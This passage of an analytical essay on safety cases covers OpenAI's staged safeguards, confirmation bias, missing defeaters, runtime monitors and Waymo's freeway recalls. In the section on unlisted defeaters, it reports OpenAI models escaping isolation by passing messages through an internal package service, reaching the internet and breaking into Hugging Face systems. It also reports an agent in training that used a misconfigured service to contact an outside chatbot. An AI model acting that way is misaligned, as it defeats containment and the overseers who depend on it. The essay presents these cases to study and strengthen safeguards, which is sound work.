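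In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safety measures at three stages, from research to public release. As 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, and OpenAI relies on different protections at each:

| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
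|---|---|---|
| Research | Sealed-off computers | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal use | OpenAI's own code, messages and systems, with internet access | The model's own good behavior, automatic filters, monitoring |
| Release | Anywhere its users take it | The model's own good behavior, automatic filters, investigation of misuse |

In effect, OpenAI treats the three stages as three environments, and good evidence for one stage isn't enough for the next. This is sensible because moving the model out of containment changes what a mistake can affect. Before that move, OpenAI also replays records of its staff's coding work through the new model, a rehearsal of the kind described earlier. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. An internal advisory group can check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, so the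 people who judge the evidence still belong to the organization that produced it.

The third stage is the hardest to argue for. The retailer can list the requests its agent will get, but a general model's developer would need a separate case for each of a huge number of uses, or a top claim broad enough to cover them all. Developers have mostly responded by limiting the claim to a few catastrophic risks, such as help with building weapons, so a retailer that adopts such a model gets no assurance about how it will handle refunds.

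Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at York, think that much of the research behind these cases uses the name but not the method. In their view, researchers treat a model as safe to release because its developer tested the finished model and found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its design, and a test flight without a crash is only one part of the argument for its safety. Feakins and colleagues also found a published example that claims a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and cites test evidence directly, without explaining how the evidence supports the claim.

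Their criticism predates OpenAI's November announcement, but it also applies to refund agents. "We ran 10,000 tests" supports the top claim only if someone explains why the tests resemble the deployment. The $500 cap is the kind of design decision they mean.

### Confirmation bias

Someone who sets out to argue that a system is safe may look for evidence that it is and pass over evidence that it isn't. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe, and Leveson is the best-known critic of starting from the presumption that it is. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case without confirmation bias.

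The standard example of a poor safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing everyone on board. Haddon-Cave (2017), a judge who had led the inquiry, recalled that fuel could come into contact with pipes at 400 degrees in the bottom of the fuselage. Leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had raised no alarm. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the safety case in 2004 and 2005, and received a large amount of paperwork. The inquiry called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers.

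But the inquiry also concluded that a careful safety case would have saved the aircraft. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who favor safety cases, accept that confirmation bias is a credible objection but reject some others, such as the belief that developers only ever write the case at the end. Each time engineers split a claim into sub-claims, Hawkins wants them to look for reasons the sub-claims might be false and resolve any they find before going further. Independent reviewers then examine the whole case.

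These habits are sensible, but nobody knows how well they work. *Safety Cases*, the paper by Habli and colleagues, says there has been very little research on whether safety cases improve safety.

In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that AI companies should publish risk reports rather than safety cases. These reports would give the strongest evidence for and against risk, including past incidents and gaps in what the company knows. He expects that a company would go ahead even without a good safety case, so its researchers would be under pressure to write a bad one. Anthropic now publishes risk reports, and the first under the third version of its safety policy ran to 104 pages, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

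The main worry about Greenblatt's proposal is that it shifts the burden of proof. A company can hide evidence of danger or avoid looking for it. Also, "we found no compelling evidence of danger" sounds like permission to proceed, whereas "we can't show that this is safe" sounds like a reason to stop. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but doubts that a poor safety case would lead anyone to act. He would allow a safety case inside the risk report, where outsiders can criticize it.

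Joshua Clymer, who has written safety cases for AI, had a better experience with the format. *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases* reports him saying that writing them made him think about faults too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. He still prefers risk reports as the basis for near-term policy.

Greenblatt's argument depends heavily on whether a failed safety case would stop the release. It is persuasive for companies racing to build the most capable model. A retailer with a working refund desk can more easily wait a month, so a safety case is probably still the better tool there, provided that the managers set the 1% limit before they see the results and pay someone to argue against release.

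### Defeaters that nobody lists

A reviewer can only consider the defeaters that someone has thought of. This problem is more basic than bias, and it is worst in open environments. Goemans and colleagues, quoted in *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, say that opaque, open-ended systems with many possible actions make it "challenging to assert the completeness of any safety analysis".

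The escape of OpenAI's models in July shows how odd an unlisted defeater can be. According to 日本時事新聞, the models were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from one another. They left each other messages by writing files to an internal service that stored software packages, and they reached the internet through the same service. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A reviewer could easily have approved the claim that the models were isolated without asking about the package service.

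One partial answer is to estimate how many defeaters are missing. Two teams could review the retailer's case independently. If one finds 12 defeaters, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, the usual estimate of the total is 12 × 10 / 8, or 15. The teams have found 14 between them, so perhaps one is missing. If only 2 were on both lists, the teams would have found 20 of an estimated 60, and the case would be far from ready. The method tends to underestimate the total, because both teams will notice the obvious defeaters and both may miss the strange ones.

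Whoever writes the case can also list what they left out. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* proposes that Anthropic's risk reports include a section on risks not considered, with a reason for each. Such a section can't cover a risk nobody has imagined, but it stops readers from assuming that a risk left out of the analysis was found to be small.

The best protection is a safeguard that works whatever the defeater turns out to be. The $500 cap, for example, limits the loss from a trick nobody foresaw. OpenAI makes a similar argument for layers of protection, so that when one fails another can catch the problem. An incident in September gave this some support. An agent in training exploited a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but it took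 two and a half hours to stop the job.

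## Checking the forecast in operation

OpenAI's monitoring caught an agent that was already misbehaving. An assessor can also use records from operation to check whether a forecast was right, if they decided before release what would count as evidence against it. Otherwise, a retailer that expects its agent to fail in 0.94% of cases may count only complaints and miss overly generous refunds, which customers rarely complain about.

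### What to record

The online retailer could have staff check 1,000 randomly chosen cases a week. For each measure, the table gives the retailer's forecast with the filter in place and a trigger, which is a result that would lead the retailer to narrow the agent's domain. The triggers and the forecast of ten requests outside the operational design domain (ODD) are invented. The other forecasts follow from the figures in the safety case.

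| What to record | Forecast for a week | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| ODD exits | 10 requests outside the domain, all passed to staff | The agent answers one itself |
| New kinds of case | 20 in the sample | 29 or more |
| Near misses | 9 failed attacks | 30 or more |
| Human takeovers | 630 cases passed to staff | More than 750 or fewer than 500 |
| Failures | 9 in the sample | 17 or more |

The sample has to be random, because staff who check only the cases that a filter or a customer flagged will miss the failures nobody noticed. Staff will find 17 or more failures in about one week in 60 if the forecast is right, and in about 70% of weeks if the failure rate has doubled. Smaller changes take longer to detect. The retailer would need about ten weeks of samples to reliably tell a failure rate of 0.94% from 1.29%, the rate without the filter.

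Recording the measures separately helps because errors can cancel out. If familiar cases go better than expected and novel cases go worse, F may match the forecast by luck. The same staff should also mark cases before and after release, so that a change in marking isn't mistaken for a change in the agent. OpenAI similarly uses the same graders for simulated and real conversations.

A near miss is an event that could have done harm but didn't. Near misses are usually more common than the failures they resemble, so they can provide earlier evidence against a forecast. Takeovers are harder to interpret, because a sudden fall in their number could mean either that the agent has improved or that the filter has stopped recognizing new cases. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) announces the state's annual record of when safety drivers took control of self-driving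 cars, which covers more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. These counts are also hard to interpret. A company could lower its count just by telling drivers to intervene less, so someone has to work out what the car would have done if the driver hadn't intervened.

### Monitoring conditions and unusual inputs

Weekly samples come too late for decisions made during operation, such as when an aircraft is landing by camera. For these, engineers add runtime monitors, which check each input or output and reject those that look unsafe. One main kind checks whether conditions are still inside the ODD, and the other checks whether an input looks unlike the training data. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared both with a third kind, which looks for unusual behavior inside the model.

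The task was to find the runway in an image. The researchers trained a small neural network on computer-generated images of landings and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 runways that it had never processed. They then added three monitors:

- The *condition monitor* checked the aircraft's position and angle against the ODD, which required it, for example, to be within three nautical miles of the runway and rolled no more than 10 degrees to either side.
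- The *unusual-input monitor* measured each image's brightness, color saturation, amount of detail and number of edges, and rejected the image if any of these was extreme by the standards of the training images.
- The *model-behavior monitor* compared the network's internal values with those it had produced when it found runways correctly.

The first three columns of figures in the table are percentages of all images. A "good" image is one the network handled correctly. The last column can be calculated from the others.

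| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Good images rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | 20.2% |
| Conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unusual inputs | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model behavior | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors rejected 41% of all images and caught about half of the errors, which amounted to 9.7% of all images. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught 8.2%, not much less. The unusual-input monitor was hardly better than chance on its own. Dario and colleagues conclude that these monitors currently make too many false rejections for safety-critical use. They chose simple versions to illustrate the three kinds, and better ones exist.

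The system may handle an unusual input well. The network can also miss the runway in an image that resembles thousands of training examples, and a detector that flags only unusual inputs won't catch that error. Attackers make this problem worse because they can design inputs to look ordinary.

A monitor may also measure the wrong things. When the researchers applied a medium-strength frosted-glass blur to the test images, the network's error rate rose to 38.6%. The unusual-input monitor caught only about 16% of those errors while rejecting 22% of the good images, which is worse than chance. With random noise, even at the lowest strength, it caught every error by rejecting almost every image. That may be acceptable if such noise is rare, but it doesn't show that the monitor can pick out the bad images.

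By rejecting landings outside the ODD, the condition monitor keeps the system where the forecast applies, a benefit these figures don't measure. Such landings might go well, but nobody has forecast how often they will. The retailer's filter detects unusual inputs, and the safety case assumed that it flags 70% of novel cases and only 5% of familiar ones. That would make it far more selective than the runway monitors, so the retailer should test it on labeled cases before relying on it.

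### Waymo's freeway expansion

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, began carrying the public on freeways in Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025, according to Fox News. By November 2026, it had added freeway service in Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company expands in steps that include closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

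Problems with construction zones began within six months. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's account to the US road-safety regulator, describes one car on April 11 and five on April 19 driving past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. The restriction applied in Phoenix, according to The American Bazaar (2026).

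On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. On June 8, its safety board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

Waymo carried out this recall of its driverless taxis through a software update. The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, slowed them down when they detected they might be in one, and changed their priorities. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. It began installing the update on June 16, started to resume freeway service on June 25, and had updated every car by June 29.

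The problem came back in the fall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the November recall papers list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9, with no collisions or injuries. A different problem also appeared on November 6, when a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police slow all the traffic behind them. The June update had improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only where a car detected that it might be in a construction zone.

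California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. The ban covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). In a statement to KQED, the DMV called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering active construction zones (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*). It cited three cars that had driven into a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, despite corrective actions taken after incidents in May.

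The date of the Burlingame incident is uncertain. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) gives November 5, but KQED puts it in the week of the ban. KQED's dating fits better with the three incidents of November 9.

The order became public on November 17, and Waymo paused freeway service in all five areas. Two days later it filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns police officers and others who direct traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished the update for it on November 6. The other concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on a permanent fix for that problem when it announced the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). In the meantime, it kept the cars off freeways.

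### What anyone could have known beforehand

Some of this was foreseeable in November 2025. Lane closures are common on freeways, and anyone writing an ODD for freeways would probably list them. The Phoenix closures were also planned, so an assessor could have used the closure schedules to estimate how often Waymo's cars would encounter one.

The next step would have been to count closures in the tests instead of miles. California's newest rules, approved in April 2026, require 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for light vehicles (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). If a car met a closure every 500 miles (an invented figure), 50,000 miles would include about 100 closures. By the rule of three, 100 closures without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 3% per closure. With thousands of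 cars on the road, even a much lower rate would produce regular incursions.

It would have been much harder to predict how the cars would fail. Few people would have guessed that a car might drive between cones because its software gave too much weight to another hazard. A tester who staged closures might have found this failure, but only with the right traffic nearby.

It's also easy to pick out the failing condition afterwards. A list for freeways would include debris, fog, merging trucks and dozens of other conditions, most of which haven't led to a recall. An assessor who flagged all of them wouldn't have predicted much. To count as a forecast, the assessment would have had to rank closures near the top in advance, for instance because they had been tested little relative to how often they came up in use.

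By June 2026 the forecast was much easier, because 13 incursions in 38 days had shown that freeways contained something the tests had missed. The remaining question was whether the fix worked for closures in general, and there was some reason to doubt it. After the April incidents, Waymo had worked on how its cars learned of closures and responded to them, but in May cars entered another construction zone by a different route.

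Waymo's cars had 11 incidents in 40 days in the fall, nearly as many as in the spring. The June update may still have helped, because the failure rate depends on how many closures the cars met, and Waymo had expanded in the meantime. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, quotes the company as calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents". If its cars had met 11,000 closures in those 40 days, they would have failed at one in a thousand. Whether that is too often depends on how much harm a failure could do, and the DMV stressed that people were working in the closed lanes.

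Waymo's update for school buses may be a second example of a fix that failed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo had updated all the affected cars by the time it filed the report in December 2025. In November 2026 the regulator began asking whether the update had failed, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after the update.

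### A good average with a bad part

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that injure someone. These figures could be accurate and the ban still justified, because a crash rate doesn't include incursions that end without a crash.

Even actual crashes in construction zones might barely change the average. Suppose that 0.1% of miles are near a closure and that human crashes are spread evenly over all miles. Suppose also that Waymo's cars crash ten times as often as people near closures, but 95% less often everywhere else. Over a distance in which people would have 100 serious crashes, Waymo would have about five elsewhere and one near closures. That is still 94% fewer than people, although construction workers would face ten times the usual danger. (These numbers are invented and say nothing about how dangerous Waymo's cars really are near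 closures.)

The lack of collisions in the 11 fall incidents is only mildly reassuring. If nearly one incursion in four led to a collision, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 11. The cars may well be much safer than that, since they can still brake for a person or a truck, but 11 incidents are too few to show it.

Waymo's average is good evidence that its cars are safer overall. That would be a strong argument against taking them off the road altogether, but only a weak one for letting them keep using freeways. The DMV's order was proportionate in this respect because it allowed service on other streets to continue.

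### Narrowing the domain and widening it again

Each time Waymo's managers responded to an incident, they first reduced where the cars could go. They did the same for flooding. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. According to NHTSA, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by April 20, before it filed that report, while it worked on a permanent fix. This order is sensible because a company can usually shrink a domain in hours, but it may need weeks to repair the software and longer to find out whether the repair worked.

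#### Setting triggers before release

A company should decide before release how many incidents will make it narrow the domain. Once incidents happen, managers stand to lose riders and revenue by narrowing it, so they are tempted to call each incident isolated.

Suppose Waymo had forecast in June that its cars would enter a closed freeway lane about once a month. If that forecast were right, four or more incidents would occur in a given 30-day period only about 2% of the time, so four would have been a reasonable trigger for taking the cars off freeways. Eight incidents occurred between October 1 and November 6, so some 30-day period must have contained at least four. Waymo would therefore have taken its cars off freeways by November 6, before the three incidents of November 9 and the state's ban.

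That calculation treats each incident as independent. When seven cars with the same software enter the same closure, as in May, the incidents are closer to one failure than to seven. To test the forecast, a company could count each closure once, however many cars enter it. It could also add a second trigger for several cars failing together, since that puts more people in danger at once.

Outsiders may also need a way to restrict where a system operates. California's new rules let emergency officials tell a company electronically to direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. This helps when the company doesn't yet know about a fire or crash.

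#### Choosing the new boundary

The cars had trouble in construction zones partly because they failed to recognize them, so a rule against entering those zones would have relied on the same faulty recognition. Leaving every freeway is a broader restriction, but the cars can follow it because a map shows which roads are freeways.

Waymo could have avoided only the stretches with scheduled work. Its June changes included better identification of planned closures, but incidents continued, so a broader, more dependable restriction made sense in November. That restriction keeps riders on city streets longer, and those streets have their own hazards, so the company also needs a forecast for the smaller domain.

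#### Evidence for widening

Waymo resumed freeway service in June, nine days after it began installing the update. Before the cars return, the DMV now wants proof that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports that the DMV hasn't given a timeline. Stating the requirement as a number would make it clearer, and an assessor can derive that number from the tolerable failure rate.

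If the highest acceptable rate is one closure entered in 1,000, the cars need to pass about 3,000 closures without entering any to show that they meet it. At one closure every 500 miles, that takes 1.5 million miles, or a sixth of all the test miles that companies reported in California in a year. Waymo could finish much faster by sending cars to closures on purpose. Ten cars that each passed ten different closures a night would need a month.

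The ban still allows tests with a trained specialist at the wheel, and Potter reports that Waymo is running them. If the specialist takes over because the car is heading into a closed lane, that should count as a failure even if no harm results. The tests should also cover different kinds of closures, such as closed ramps, lanes marked only by cones, and officers directing traffic, with enough clean passes of each.

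Service can then return in steps, perhaps starting with one city and a lower trigger than before. Closures that engineers used to build the fix can't count towards the 3,000.
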